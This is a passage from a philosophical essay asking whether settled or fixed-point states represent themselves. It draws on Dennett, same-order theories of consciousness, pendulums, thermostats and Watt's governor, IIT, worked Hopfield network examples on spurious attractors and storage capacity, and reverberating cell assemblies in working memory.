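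Daniel Dennett ties content to interpretation instead. On his view, a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as having them, and if this works much better than the practical alternatives. We can predict a chess program's next move far more easily by assuming that it wants to win than by tracing the current through its circuits. Someone who doesn't know the network's equations can predict which way the robot will turn by assuming that it remembers which door opened. Assuming that the robot's memory also represents itself doesn't change our predictions of its turns, so on this view we have no reason to assume it.

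If an experimenter pushes the unit's activity from 0.96 down to 0.5, it climbs back. The slope of the update map already predicts this, so the recovery gives us no reason to treat the state as representing itself. A better test is to push the activity to −0.96 after the left door has opened. This robot will then turn right, just as if the right door had opened. If another robot went back to check the doors when someone had tampered with its memory, and otherwise relied on its memory, we would have to treat it as keeping track of the state of its own memory to predict what it did. On Dennett's view, that would be enough for it to represent that state.

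### Whether a self-representing state can be wrong

Representations can usually be wrong, as when a fuel gauge sticks or a frog snaps at a lead pellet. The relation x = f(x) leaves no room for this kind of mistake, because a state that differs from its update is not a fixed point. When an associative memory settles into a wrong pattern, the error is about the stored pattern rather than the settled state itself.

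Treating f(x) as the state's description of x, and the residual as the size of the mistake, would make room for error, but it doesn't fit the numbers well. The unit would misdescribe itself as it climbs, and settling would correct the description. But the residual is also tiny near 0, so the description would be almost perfect when the unit was about to move far away, and completely perfect at the unstable point 0. Also, a difference between x and f(x) is just a change of state unless something in the network treats it as a mistake.

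A state that can't be wrong about itself can still have content if it belongs to a system in which other states can be wrong about themselves. "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, but it is still about the speaker, and its words also occur in sentences that can be false, such as "I am in Paris". A thought about itself can also be false, as "This thought was caused by LSD" usually is. The fixed-point equation doesn't supply a system in which such errors are possible.

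Same-order theorists want infallibility only about a state's existence, not its properties, since that is enough to ensure that the state represented exists. Kriegel leaves open whether this also holds for versions of the theory in which one part of the state represents another.

Levine (2006) and Weisberg (2008), in *Same old, same old*, argued that same-order theories still face much of this trouble. Kidd (2009), in *Phenomenal consciousness with infallible self-representation*, restates Weisberg's objection in detail. Suppose someone looks at a tomato, and the outward-directed part of the state represents red while the self-directed part represents the state as an experience of green. If the experience is greenish, the outward-directed part contributes nothing to its colour, just as the perception contributes nothing when a higher-order thought has no target. Requiring both parts to be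 present rules out a missing target, but it doesn't stop the self-directed part from misrepresenting some or all of the other part's qualities.

Kriegel accepts in his 2009 book that the experience would be greenish. As Levine explains, Kriegel calls what the outward content contributes "schmalitative character" and reserves "qualitative character" for what the state represents itself as having. The two normally coincide, and when they don't, qualitative character determines what the experience is like. This is consistent, but it concedes Weisberg's main point that the self-directed content determines what the experience is like. It also supports Levine's claim that the two-part version brings back the problem of the missing target, because it is then unclear why the experience should change when the outward part disappears.

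Kidd instead tries to remove the mismatch. He proposes that self-misrepresentation is logically possible but can't in fact happen inside a conscious state. This depends partly on how the state is put together and partly on a kind of content that works like "here", which always refers to wherever the speaker is. But errors about red and green concern what the state is like, not which state it is. If the self-directed part only picks out the state, it can't contain such errors, and the outward-directed part then has to determine what the experience is like.

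A settled network could provide a guarantee rather like Kidd's, and this may be the best use a same-order theorist could make of attractors. Suppose that the first of the two mutually exciting units from the opening section stores which door opened, and the second represents the state of the first. If they update one after the other, their signs agree from the first update on. A mismatch is possible in principle, but not in a settled state. This guarantee would still need a theory of content on which the second unit represents the first, and the interaction that makes the units agree can also make the first unit wrong about the door. Suppose the left door opens and the first unit starts at 0.1, but the second happens to start at −0.1. If the first unit updates first, it takes the second unit's sign, and both settle at −0.96. The second unit then represents the first correctly, but the first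 misrepresents the door, and the robot turns right.

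## Thermostats, pendulums and other stable equilibria

None of the main theories of content implies that a state is about itself because it has settled. A defender could answer that settling is a form of self-representation those theories overlook. But if satisfying x = f(x) were enough for a state to represent itself, then a pendulum hanging still, a ball at the bottom of a bowl and a room held at 20 degrees would all represent themselves. Almost nobody believes that, so satisfying the equation can't be enough. Philosophers call this a liberality objection, because it faults a theory for giving a mental property to too many things.

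The defender could reply that f was meant to be a network's own processing of its state, and that a pendulum doesn't process anything. But a network's update rule only describes how one physical state leads to the next, as the laws of motion do for a pendulum. To exclude the pendulum, the defender needs a property that networks have and pendulums lack, and most replies to the objection propose one.

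### A pendulum at rest

A pendulum with a weight of mass m on a rigid rod of length l obeys

d²θ/dt² = −(g/l) sin θ − (b/m) dθ/dt

Here θ is the rod's angle from hanging straight down, g is the acceleration due to gravity and b is the amount of friction. Gravity pulls the weight back towards the bottom, and friction slows it. The state has to include the velocity as well as the angle, because a weight moving through the bottom swings past it. The update map f takes the angle and velocity at one moment to the angle and velocity one second later.

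When the pendulum hangs still, both terms on the right are zero, so its state doesn't change. Hanging still is therefore a fixed point, and it remains one whatever length of time we count as a step, unlike the states of the two alternating units.

Balancing upside down is also a fixed point, but an unstable one. Suppose the rod is 1 metre long and b/m is 0.5 per second. Near the bottom, the swings shrink by about 22% every second, so a 10-degree swing is below 1 degree after ten seconds. Near the top, a small tilt grows roughly eighteenfold every second. Friction drains energy whenever the weight moves, so the pendulum eventually comes to rest, which it can do only at the bottom or the top. The basin of the hanging state is every combination of angle and velocity except those that would leave the pendulum balanced upside down, which a random push has zero probability of producing.

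A pendulum has a stable state, a basin of attraction and dynamics of its own, and its resting state leads to itself. The same is true of a ball in a bowl, where the slope of the bowl replaces the rod.

### Thermostats and the Watt governor

If a room's heater works harder the further the temperature falls below 20 degrees, the temperature settles where the heater's output equals the heat lost to the cold air outside. This is slightly below 20, because the heater has to stay partly on to replace the lost heat. If the heater is strong enough for the weather, the room settles there from any starting temperature, so the basin of attraction includes them all. With an on-off thermostat, which might switch the heater on at 19.5 degrees and off at 20.5, the temperature keeps cycling and never settles. If settling were what made a system represent itself, switching the first room to an on-off thermostat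 would stop it from representing itself.

Unlike a pendulum, a thermostat has a sensor, such as a metal strip that bends as the room warms. The philosopher David Chalmers writes in his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"* that a thermostat "can be naturally construed as representing the world's temperature". If the strip's bend represents anything, it represents the room's temperature, and it does so in the same way whether that temperature is steady at 20 degrees or just passing through.

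Even this much content is disputed. The standard test case is James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine running at a nearly constant speed. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball. As the spindle speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine slows, the arms drop and open the valve again.

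Each arm is a pendulum on a spinning support. In the equations that Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, take from earlier work on the governor, the arm's angle ψ from the vertical obeys

d²ψ/dt² = (nω)² sin ψ cos ψ − (g/l) sin ψ − (b/m) dψ/dt

where ω is the flywheel's speed and n is the gear ratio between flywheel and spindle. If the spindle stops, the first term disappears and leaves the pendulum's equation. The flywheel speeds up or slows down according to the difference between the engine's torque, k cos ψ, and the load on it, G. The whole system is at equilibrium when

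cos ψ = G/k and (nω)² = g/(l cos ψ)

The load therefore determines the angle at which the arms settle, and this angle determines the speed. If the load increases by a fifth, the arms settle lower and the engine runs about 9% slower. The settled angle carries information about both the speed and the load.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that the governor works without representations, and offered it as a model for how minds might work. He contrasted it with an imaginary computer-based governor that would repeatedly measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to move the valve, and move it. *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (Bechtel, 1998) argues that the governor does use representations. Both accept that a representation is a state that stands in for something else, and so lets a system respond appropriately to that thing. They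 disagree about whether the angle of the governor's arms stands in for the speed of the engine.

Van Gelder points out that standard explanations of Watt's governor never mention representations. Bechtel replies that they still describe the arms as registering the speed for the valve, even if they don't use the word. Watt added the arms because the speed of a flywheel can't move a valve directly, but the angle of an arm can. Van Gelder also argues that the angle doesn't correlate properly with the speed, since it lags behind except at equilibrium. He adds that the angle and the speed continuously determine each other, and that this relationship is too subtle to count as representation. Bechtel answers that a representation can lag behind or be wrong, and that one thing can stand in for another while also changing it.

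Bechtel seems to have the better case on the definition the two share, though Tonneau thinks they probably disagree because they conceive of representation differently. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) attributes most of the discomfort with Bechtel's reading to the fact that the governor's parts interact only by force. That is a poor reason to deny that the parts represent, because neurons also affect one another physically.

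The angle of a governor's arms lags behind the engine's speed, so the governor is a more accurate gauge once it settles and the angle matches the speed exactly. But even then it gauges the engine rather than itself.

Baltieri and his co-authors showed that one can go further and describe the governor as making inferences. They used active inference, a theory on which an organism perceives by adjusting its estimates to fit its senses, and acts by changing the world to fit its estimates. In their model, the arm angle is the governor's sensory input, and the engine has a hidden state that drifts back towards a target angle ψ₀, with random noise in both. They assumed that the drift is very fast, which pins the governor's estimate to ψ₀. Reducing the remaining prediction error then means changing an action a at the rate

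da/dt = −sin(ψ₀) (k/I) (ψ − ψ₀)

where I measures how hard it is to change the flywheel's speed. This is the usual equation for the engine's speed near equilibrium. When the arms are too high, the engine slows just as it would if the governor expected them to be at ψ₀ and acted to make this true.

The match is less impressive than it sounds, because they chose some of the constants to produce it. For example, they set the precision of the governor's "measurements" to k/I. They also don't think the governor really infers anything. The noise and the drift rate belong to a scientist's description, and in their view looking for them inside the governor would be a category mistake. They add that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

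This reading still comes closer to self-representation than Bechtel's does. The governor supposedly predicts the angle of its own arms, and at equilibrium the prediction is exactly right. A settled governor would therefore contain an accurate representation of its own state if the estimate were a real part of it, but the device has only the arms and no separate estimate of their angle. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) describes the governor as *being* a model of its environment, from an observer's point of view, without *having* one. The paper suggests that we are justified in attributing a model to a system if doing so leads to new testable predictions. The governor's equations already predict what it does, so this test gives no reason to attribute an estimate to it.

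### Requiring more than a fixed point

One way to exclude the pendulum is to require that a state already represent something else before settling can make it represent itself. The thermostat's sensor meets this requirement, and so do the governor's arms if Bechtel is right, so they can replace the pendulum in the objection. Some pendulums meet it too. A builder's plumb line is a weight on a string, and its settled position represents the vertical to the builder, who has to wait for the weight to stop swinging before the line is accurate. Settling makes the line's content about the vertical accurate, but the builder's use of the line supplied that content. A thermostat whose sensor has jammed at 20 degrees is even more fixed than one that works, but its reading gives no information about the room.

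The defender could instead require that learning or selection produced the basin. This excludes a ball in a natural hollow, but it may not exclude thermostats and governors, which people designed, because Bechtel counts social as well as biological selection as a source of functions. Excluding designed systems doesn't help much. Natural selection produced the mechanisms that return a healthy person's body to about 37 degrees after exercise or a cold swim, and a thermostat that learns a household's habits owes its target to learning. Neither temperature seems to represent itself. Fixedness does contribute something in the body's case, because selection favoured those mechanisms for keeping the temperature steady. But a steady temperature is useful because the body's chemistry depends on it, and it can be useful in that way without being about anything.

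A more promising requirement is that the system have many attractors and use them flexibly. A damped pendulum has only one stable state, so it can't record anything. But even an egg tray with 30 hollows has 30 attractors for a ball, whose resting place can store nearly five bits, so the requirement depends on flexible use. If a robot records the day of a 30-day month by placing a ball in the tray, and consults it to decide both when to water the plants and when to pay the rent, the ball's position represents the date.

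Settling is more useful here than in the other cases, because the ball stays put until the robot needs it and rolls back after a small knock. This makes the ball a good memory, and may be why attractors are useful in brains. But the robot could also write the date on paper, even though smudged ink doesn't return to its place. Either record would be partly about itself only if the robot also kept track of the record's condition, like the robot that rechecks the doors after tampering.

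The defender can also weaken the claim and say only that settling is necessary for self-representation. Pendulums are then not counterexamples, because they lack something else that is required. But that claim also needs support, and some cases count against it. A program that reads its own code, like the one Szangolies describes, changes state at every step as it does so, and it refers to itself, in whatever sense a program can, before it stops.

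The weaker claim that a state must last long enough to be useful looks true, because using a state takes time. But this only limits how fast the state can change. A state that drifts slowly enough meets the requirement without being fixed, and a network that reaches a fixed point just before new input arrives may not hold its state long enough.

### Accepting the result

The remaining option is to say that simple devices do have the property in question. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers takes a related view about the thermostat seriously. He starts from the idea that experience accompanies information, where a system has information if it can be in different states that have different effects. A thermostat has three such states, for heating, cooling and doing nothing, so it would have three kinds of experience. He compares them to seeing all black, all white and all grey, but says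 even this comparison gives them too much structure.

His main argument is that dogs and mice plausibly have experiences, and that there is no obvious place to stop as we go down in complexity through fish and slugs to thermostats. He would find it odd if a system with n elements lacked consciousness while one with n + 1 had it. He adds that if experience is a fundamental property, we should expect it to be widespread, as other fundamental properties are. He doesn't claim to have shown that thermostats have experiences, and he considers limits on the principle that might exclude them.

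Even if Chalmers is right to attribute experience to a thermostat, this gives very little support to the idea that fixed points represent themselves, because he does not think the thermostat is aware of itself. He writes that it "will not be self-conscious", and in his commentary on Lloyd he finds it plausible that a system could have experiences while thinking only about the world. He also does not think that settling into a stable state produces experience. He says he doesn't know whether a thermostat in one constant state would have any experience, but his intuition is that some activity is necessary.

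One limit he considers is that experience might require a system to amplify information, so that the information strongly affects what happens later. Attractors do not fit this requirement well, at least if amplifying means enlarging small differences, because small differences shrink near a stable fixed point.

This result is harder for a same-order theorist to accept than for Chalmers. Same-order theories are supposed to explain why some perceptions are conscious and others, like those of Armstrong's driver on automatic pilot, aren't. If the driver's brain settles into stable states as he steers, and settling is enough for self-representation, then his unconscious perceptions represent themselves, and a same-order theory would imply that they are conscious. Chalmers answers a similar worry about his own view by suggesting that information we call unconscious may come with experience that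 belongs to some other subject within the brain. He suggests that a person's own experience may be distinguished by the availability of its information for global control and report. If a same-order theorist borrows this answer, the driver is unaware because his perceptions aren't available in this way, and self-representation no longer explains his lack of awareness.

Integrated information theory also implies that some very simple systems are conscious. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) presents the theory as an account of the properties of experience in physical terms. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory requires a conscious system to be a group of elements that have causal power over one another, so only systems with feedback loops can be conscious. A quantity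 called Φ measures how much of this power belongs to the whole group and would disappear if we divided the group into parts.

Brette, in *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*, objects that the theory makes virtually everything conscious, including thermostats. This is an overstatement, because a sensor that just switches a heater on and off has no loop inside it. There is a loop only if we count the air in the room as part of the system.

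The theory has implications that many people find absurd. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a simple circuit for correcting errors in data, if large enough, would apparently be far more conscious than a human. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson published the reply from Tononi, the theory's creator, who accepted that large, simple grids of logic gates would be conscious.

Version 3.0 of the theory contains a much smaller example, a light detector made of a detector unit and a memory unit. The detector unit receives two signals from outside and one from the memory unit, and turns on when at least two of the three are on. The memory unit copies the detector unit's previous state, which makes the detector unit more sensitive just after it has detected light. According to the theory, this pair has a Φ of 1 and a minimal experience, roughly that things are "like this rather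 than not like this". The experience isn't of light, because each unit carries information only about the past and future of the other. A heat detector with the same wiring would have the same experience.

With one outside signal on, the detector turns on whenever the memory unit is on, so the two parts copy each other. If both are on or both are off, nothing changes, and the pair is at a fixed point. If only one is on, they swap values at every step, like the two alternating units. The theory assigns the same experience to all four states, whether or not the pair has settled.

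Proponents of the theory describe the contents of such a system as self-referential, since they concern only the system's own elements. This is probably the most appealing part of the theory for someone looking for self-representing states, but the self-reference comes from the wiring and is also present when the pair alternates. By the same reasoning, a feedforward network whose successive layers converge on a fixed point, as some deep networks do, would have no experience.

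## Memory retrieval and false attractors in Hopfield networks

A Hopfield network repairs a damaged pattern of activity by settling into an attractor. The physicist John Hopfield wanted a memory that returns a complete item when given part of it. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) gives the example of retrieving a full journal reference, with both authors, the journal, the volume and the page, from the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)". The network stores items as attractors, so some of its fixed points are memories, but it also has many fixed points that nobody stored. This makes it a good test of whether being a fixed point has anything to do with what a state represents.

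### Six units and two memories

Each unit has the value +1 or −1, written + or − below. (Hopfield used 1 and 0, but most later work uses ±1.) To store a set of patterns, the network sets the weight between each pair of units by the Hebb rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together:

w_ij = (1/N) Σ_μ ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ, with w_ii = 0

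Here N is the number of units and ξ_i^μ is the value of unit i in pattern μ. Each pattern adds 1/N to the weight between two units if their values match and subtracts 1/N if they differ. The weight is the same in both directions, and no unit connects to itself.

Suppose six units store A = (+++---) and B = (+-+-+-). Units 1 and 3 match in both patterns, so the weight between them is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. Units 1 and 4 differ in both, so their weight is −1/3. Units 1 and 2 match in A but differ in B, so their weight is 0. Across all the pairs, units 1, 3, 4 and 6 are connected to one another, and units 2 and 5 are connected only to each other.

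After this the weights stay fixed and only the activity changes. The network picks one unit at random and adds up the signals that reach it from the others:

h_i = Σ_j w_ij s_j

where s_j is the present value of unit j. The unit becomes + if h_i is positive and − if it is negative, and keeps its value if h_i is zero. Then the network picks another unit. With this kind of updating, a state is a fixed point if no unit would change, whichever one the network picked.

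Suppose the network starts from the cue (-++---), which is A with the first unit wrong. Unit 1 receives 1/3 from unit 3 and 1/3 from each of units 4 and 6, because a negative weight times a negative value is positive. The total is +1, so unit 1 becomes +. None of the other five units would change if the network updated it first, so the cue always turns into A, which then stays the same.

The cue (+-+---) differs from A and B by one unit each. Units 2 and 5 are both −, and each pushes the other towards +. If unit 2 updates first, the network ends in A, and if unit 5 updates first, it ends in B. Hopfield's larger networks behaved similarly. From an ambiguous start, they ended up more or less by chance in one of the memories it most resembled.

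Hopfield showed that such a network must settle by defining a quantity he called energy:

E = −½ Σ_{i≠j} w_ij s_i s_j

A pair of units lowers the energy if their values match and their weight is positive, or if their values differ and their weight is negative. In the cue (-++---), three of the six pairs among units 1, 3, 4 and 6 lower the energy and three raise it, so they cancel. The remaining pair, units 2 and 5, contributes −1/3, so the energy is −0.33. In A, all seven connected pairs lower the energy, giving −7/3, or −2.33.

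When unit i changes by Δs_i, the energy changes by

ΔE = −Δs_i h_i

This formula requires the weights to be the same in both directions. A unit changes only to match the sign of h_i, so Δs_i and h_i have the same sign and ΔE is negative. For unit 1, Δs_i is 2 and h_i is 1, so the energy falls by 2, as it did above. Because every change lowers the energy, the network can never return to a state it has left. It has only 64 states, so it must eventually stop changing.

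The argument fails when the weights between two units differ in the two directions. Hopfield ran networks of 30 units with random weights of this kind. Most runs still ended in a stable state, but some ended in a simple cycle, and others wandered irregularly while staying close to one particular state. He concluded that such a network could still serve as a memory, which suggests that a state can act as one without being exactly fixed.

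### False attractors

Reversing the sign of every unit leaves each product s_i s_j, and therefore the energy, unchanged. The reverse of A, (---+++), also has an energy of −2.33, and it is as stable as A because every h_i changes sign too. Likewise, the reverse of B, (-+-+-+), has the same energy and stability as B. A, B and their reverses are the only stable states in the six-unit network.

Hopfield stored five random memories in 30 units, which should give ten stable states, counting the reverse of each memory. When he started the network from random states, about 85% of the runs ended in one of those ten and another 5% ended very near one. The remaining 10% ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning".

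Many false attractors are mixtures, in which each unit takes the value it has in most of a small group of stored patterns. A network of eight units storing three patterns can have a mixture.

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pattern | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | −2.5 |
| Second pattern | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | − | −2.5 |
| Third pattern | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − | −2.5 |
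| Majority | + | + | + | − | + | − | − | − | −1.5 |

The state in the last row matches each stored pattern in six of the eight units. Its energy is higher than theirs, but changing any single unit would raise it further, so a network that reaches this state stays there.

A mixture needs an odd number of patterns, because the votes of an even number can tie. The cue (+-+---) was in effect a mixture of A and B. It had the right value wherever the two agree, but they disagree on units 2 and 5, so neither value had a majority there and the network settled into one memory or the other.

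Gayrard (2025) proves in *Mixed Memories in Hopfield Networks* that mixtures satisfy x = f(x) in large networks that store few enough random patterns. Earlier evidence came from simulations and non-rigorous calculations, except in the simplest cases. Mixtures far outnumber memories. A network of 1,000 units that stores ten patterns has 20 stable states for the patterns and their reverses. It also has 960 mixtures of three, because there are 120 ways to choose three patterns and eight ways to combine their original and reversed forms, as well as mixtures of five or more.

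The remaining false attractors are spin-glass states, named after disordered magnets that can freeze into many different arrangements. They resemble each stored pattern no more than a random state would. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, found evidence that these states form when mixtures of very many patterns merge, and called them truly "spurious".

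### How many patterns a network can store

When a network is in one of its stored patterns, that pattern contributes a term of size about 1 to each input h_i, with the sign that keeps unit i in its current state. The other patterns add random noise, typically of size about √(p/N) for p patterns stored in N units. With ten patterns in 100 units this is about 0.3, so a unit flips only if the noise has the wrong sign and is more than three times its typical size. Storing more patterns increases the noise. Units that flip also weaken the signal to all the others, so retrieval collapses abruptly.

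Amit and his co-authors calculated where the collapse occurs in a very large network with random patterns. Let α = p/N be the number of patterns per unit, and let m be the overlap between the settled state and the pattern nearest to it, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. If the updates involve no random errors, the overlap has to satisfy

m = erf(m / √(2αr))

where erf is an S-shaped function that reaches 1 for large inputs. The quantity r describes the noise from the other patterns, and it is 1 when retrieval is perfect. The value m = 0 always solves the equation. If α is below about 0.138, there is also a stable solution with m close to 1, and above 0.138 there is none. A network of 1,000 units can therefore store about 138 random patterns.

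This result comes from the replica method, a technique from physics that isn't mathematically rigorous. The result agrees fairly well with Hopfield's own simulations, in which recall became poor at about 0.15 patterns per unit.

At the storage limit, about 138 patterns for a network of 1,000 units, about 1.5% of the units in a retrieved pattern are wrong. To retrieve patterns without errors, a network of N units has to store fewer than about N/(2 ln N) patterns, which is 72 for 1,000 units. Between 72 and 138 patterns, a stored pattern is typically not a fixed point. The network settles at a nearby fixed point, which serves as a slightly inaccurate memory of the pattern.

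Energy doesn't reliably separate memories from false attractors either. According to Amit and his co-authors, memories have the lowest energy only below about 0.05 patterns per unit. Between about 0.05 and 0.138, spin-glass states have lower energy than the memories, though the memories remain stable. Mixtures of three patterns disappear above about 0.03.

### What makes a settled state a memory

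Correct memories, reversed ones and mixtures all satisfy x = f(x), so satisfying the equation doesn't show that a state represents something the network learned. The reversed patterns show that no other feature of the dynamics can settle this either. Suppose one six-unit network learns A and B, and another learns their reverses, (---+++) and (-+-+-+). Reversing a pattern doesn't change the products in the Hebb rule, so both networks end up with the same weights, and therefore the same update rule, energies and attractors. Yet (---+++) is a false attractor in the first network and a correct memory in the second. Only their learning histories differ, so anyone who thinks the state is a memory in one network but not in the other has to appeal to history, as Millikan and Shea do.

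Whether (---+++) works as a record of A also depends on how the state is read out. Both A and B begin with +, so a readout could reverse the whole state whenever the first unit is −, which would recover A exactly. A readout that uses the six values directly would get every unit wrong.

Whether a mixture counts as a false memory also depends on the network's history and use, since a good learner should produce some mixtures. *Inferring Concepts from Noisy Examples in Hopfield-like Neural Networks* (Benedetti, Fischetti and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that store several noisy examples of each hidden pattern, or archetype, but never receive the archetype itself. In one setting, each unit of an example has an 87.5% chance of matching the archetype. A mixture that takes the majority value of three such examples at each unit matches the archetype at about 96% of units, so it is closer to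 the archetype than any of the stored examples.

They adjusted the Hebb rule to account for the average similarity between examples of the same archetype. They then simulated networks of up to 8,192 units with four examples per archetype, and found stable states that were closer to the archetype than to any example. Some of these states resembled all four examples equally, while others resembled one example most or left one out. Because each run started at the archetype itself, the simulations show that such attractors exist, but not how often a new noisy example would lead to one.

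According to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), researchers treated false attractors as defects for most of the field's history, and Hopfield later proposed an "unlearning" procedure that raises their energy. The paper also cites recent results in which new attractors form near examples that the network never stored but that come from the same source as the stored ones. Such an attractor satisfies the same fixed-point equation whether it counts as a false memory or a correct generalisation, which depends on whether the network is meant to recall its examples or recognise new ones.

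None of this yet gives a settled state any content about itself. The best argument that it has such content starts from h_i, which combines the values of the other units with the correlations the network learned. In effect, h_i is the other units' estimate of what unit i should be. At a fixed point every estimate has the right sign, so one could say that the state describes itself correctly, part by part. Khona and Fiete (2022), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, write that stored patterns "stabilize themselves", which is consistent with this reading. The reading also resembles Kriegel's proposal that one part of a conscious state represents another.

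But these estimates are just as correct in a mixture or a spin-glass state as in a memory. If they are about anything, they are about the unit's value in the learned patterns, which is why they can repair a damaged cue. The network also doesn't check a unit against its estimate. When it repaired (-++---), unit 1 was − and the estimate was +, and the update set the unit to + without recording the disagreement. A network that represented the condition of its own state would need to keep track of such disagreements, and a plain Hopfield network has no units for this. Its settled state affects only the units that sustain it, unless something outside the network reads it.

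One settled state might represent something about the network itself. In Hopfield's version with values of 1 and 0, the state in which every unit is off is always stable. If every unit also has a raised threshold for switching on, a cue that resembles none of the memories tends to end in this silent state. Hopfield interpreted this as positive recognition that the cue is unfamiliar. The energy of a state can also serve as a sign of familiarity. If whatever reads the network's output uses the silent state this way, the state represents the fact that none of the network's memories matches the cue. That is closer to self-representation than anything in a pendulum or a governor. Still, the silent state represents the relation between the cue and the stored patterns, not itself, and it has this meaning only because of how someone set the thresholds.

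### What survives settling

Suppose a network has 100 units and can start in any of its 2¹⁰⁰ states with equal probability. The starting state then carries 100 bits of information. If every run ends in one of ten attractors, the settled state can carry at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so at least 96 bits of information about the start cannot be recovered from the settled state alone.

Hopfield's network of 30 units is a real case of this kind, although only 85% of its runs ended in the ten expected states. Even if the other 15% could have ended in any state, the settled state carries at most about 8 of the original 30 bits. It probably carries far fewer, because some of the ten states attracted up to 20 times as many runs as others.

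The six-unit network begins with 6 bits. Its four attractors are equally likely, so its settled state carries 2 bits, but only about 1.1 of these are about where the network started. The rest come from chance, because the outcome for cues such as (+-+---) depends on which unit the network happens to pick first.

The network is useful because it discards this information about the cue, including the cue's errors. The settled state also contains more information about the stored item than the cue did. A reader who has never seen the stored references can learn both authors' names and the page number from the settled state, even though the cue lacked the first author and the page number. These details come from the weights, which hold what the network learned earlier.

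A memory retrieved by a Hopfield network does not show how reliable the retrieval was, which counts against the idea that the state represents itself by indicating its own reliability, as Dretske's theory would allow. When Hopfield started the 30-unit network five or fewer units away from a memory, it reached the nearest memory more than 90% of the time. When he started it 12 units away, it did so only about 20% of the time, which is twice what chance would give. But a memory has exactly the same activity values whether the network retrieves it from a good cue or by luck from a poor one. Before the network settles, a reader could count the disagreements between the cue and the network's estimates, but after it settles there are no disagreements.

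### Networks with higher capacity

Later versions of the network store far more patterns by changing the energy function. Gayrard writes the general form, up to a constant, as

E = −Σ_μ F(m_μ)

where m_μ is the overlap between the present state and pattern μ. If F(x) = x²/2, this is essentially Hopfield's network. Dense Hopfield networks use a higher power, such as x⁴/4, and modern ones use an exponential. A steeper function gives more weight to the closest pattern, so the many patterns with small overlaps interfere less. For a power k, the number of patterns that the network can store grows roughly as N^(k−1), and for an exponential it grows exponentially with N.

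Changing F also changes which false attractors exist. Reversed patterns are stable if F has the same value for x and −x, as x²/2 and x⁴/4 do. The exponential lacks this symmetry, so a modern network doesn't automatically store the reverse of each pattern. The argument about two networks with opposite memories and identical weights therefore doesn't apply to modern networks. But Gayrard proves that mixtures are fixed points in all three models, so a modern network can still settle into a state that isn't a stored pattern.

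How much false attractors matter in practice depends on the cue. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Associative Memory* (2026) explains why a randomly corrupted memory almost never starts in the basin of a mixture if the network is large. The cue keeps a substantial overlap with its own memory, but in a network of N units its overlap with every other memory is only about 1/√N, or 0.01 for 10,000 units. To reach a mixture of three memories, it would need a substantial overlap with all three at once. This assumes random damage, so a cue that blends several memories could still end in a mixture. The paper also finds that networks with steeper energy functions typically retrieve memories faster and with fewer errors when they succeed, but have an extra attractor that resembles no memory.

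Changing the units can eliminate mixtures altogether. In *Statistical mechanics of vector Hopfield network near and above saturation* (2025), each unit is an arrow that can point in any direction in a space of several dimensions. Simulations that started from a mixture of three patterns stayed near it at first but always ended in one of the three. A settled state in such a network is a better sign of a genuine memory because one source of false memories is gone. What the memory is about still depends on which patterns the network learned.

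The amount of information that survives changes more. Gayrard's basic condition for the modern network allows up to roughly 2^(N/2) patterns to be fixed points. The result applies to very large networks, but if we apply it directly to 100 units, a settled state could carry about 50 bits about its starting state instead of 3.3. However, the attractors would be closer together, so each could correct fewer errors. A refined version of the condition approaches 2^N patterns, which is every state the network has, as the exponential gets steeper. A network at that limit would preserve all the information in its starting state, but only because it would never change state, like the single unit whose update rule was f(x) = x.

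## Reverberating cell assemblies and persistent activity in working memory

A Hopfield network holds a retrieved memory for as long as nothing disturbs it, because its units keep one another in their current states. In 1949 Donald Hebb proposed that groups of neurons do something similar. A memory that has to last a few seconds, such as a phone number someone is about to dial, would then be a loop of firing that continues after the stimulus ends. Several theories of consciousness rely on such loops, and according to one of them, a group of neurons firing in a loop reads its own state.

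### How a loop keeps firing

According to *Neural Synchrony and Network Dynamics in Social Interaction*, Hebb took the idea of reverberating circuits from Rafael Lorente de Nó, who had described closed chains of neurons that re-excite themselves. Hebb added that experience could build such circuits, because his learning rule strengthens the connections between cells that a stimulus often activates together. The result is a cell assembly, a group of cells that excite one another, so activity can keep circulating after the stimulus has gone.

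Excitation has to be strong enough to offset the natural decay of firing, but inhibition has to stop it from running away. A simple model of one assembly is

τ dr/dt = −r + F(r), with F(r) = 50r²/(r² + 400)

Here r is the average firing rate in spikes per second, τ sets how fast firing decays without feedback, and F is the assembly's feedback to itself, minus the inhibition it triggers. The rate stays constant where r = F(r), which happens at 0, 10 and 40. The slope of F is 0 at r = 0, 1.6 at r = 10 and 0.4 at r = 40. The rates 0 and 40 are stable because the slope there is below 1, and 10 is the border between their basins.

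A stimulus that drives the assembly to 8 spikes per second stores no memory, because the rate falls back to 0. If the stimulus drives it to 12, the rate rises to 40 and stays there. A burst of inhibition that pushes the rate below 10 erases the memory. If inhibition lowered the ceiling on feedback from 50 to anything below 40, the high state would disappear, and the assembly could no longer store a memory by firing. In real cortex, background input keeps neurons firing at a few spikes per second even in the low state.

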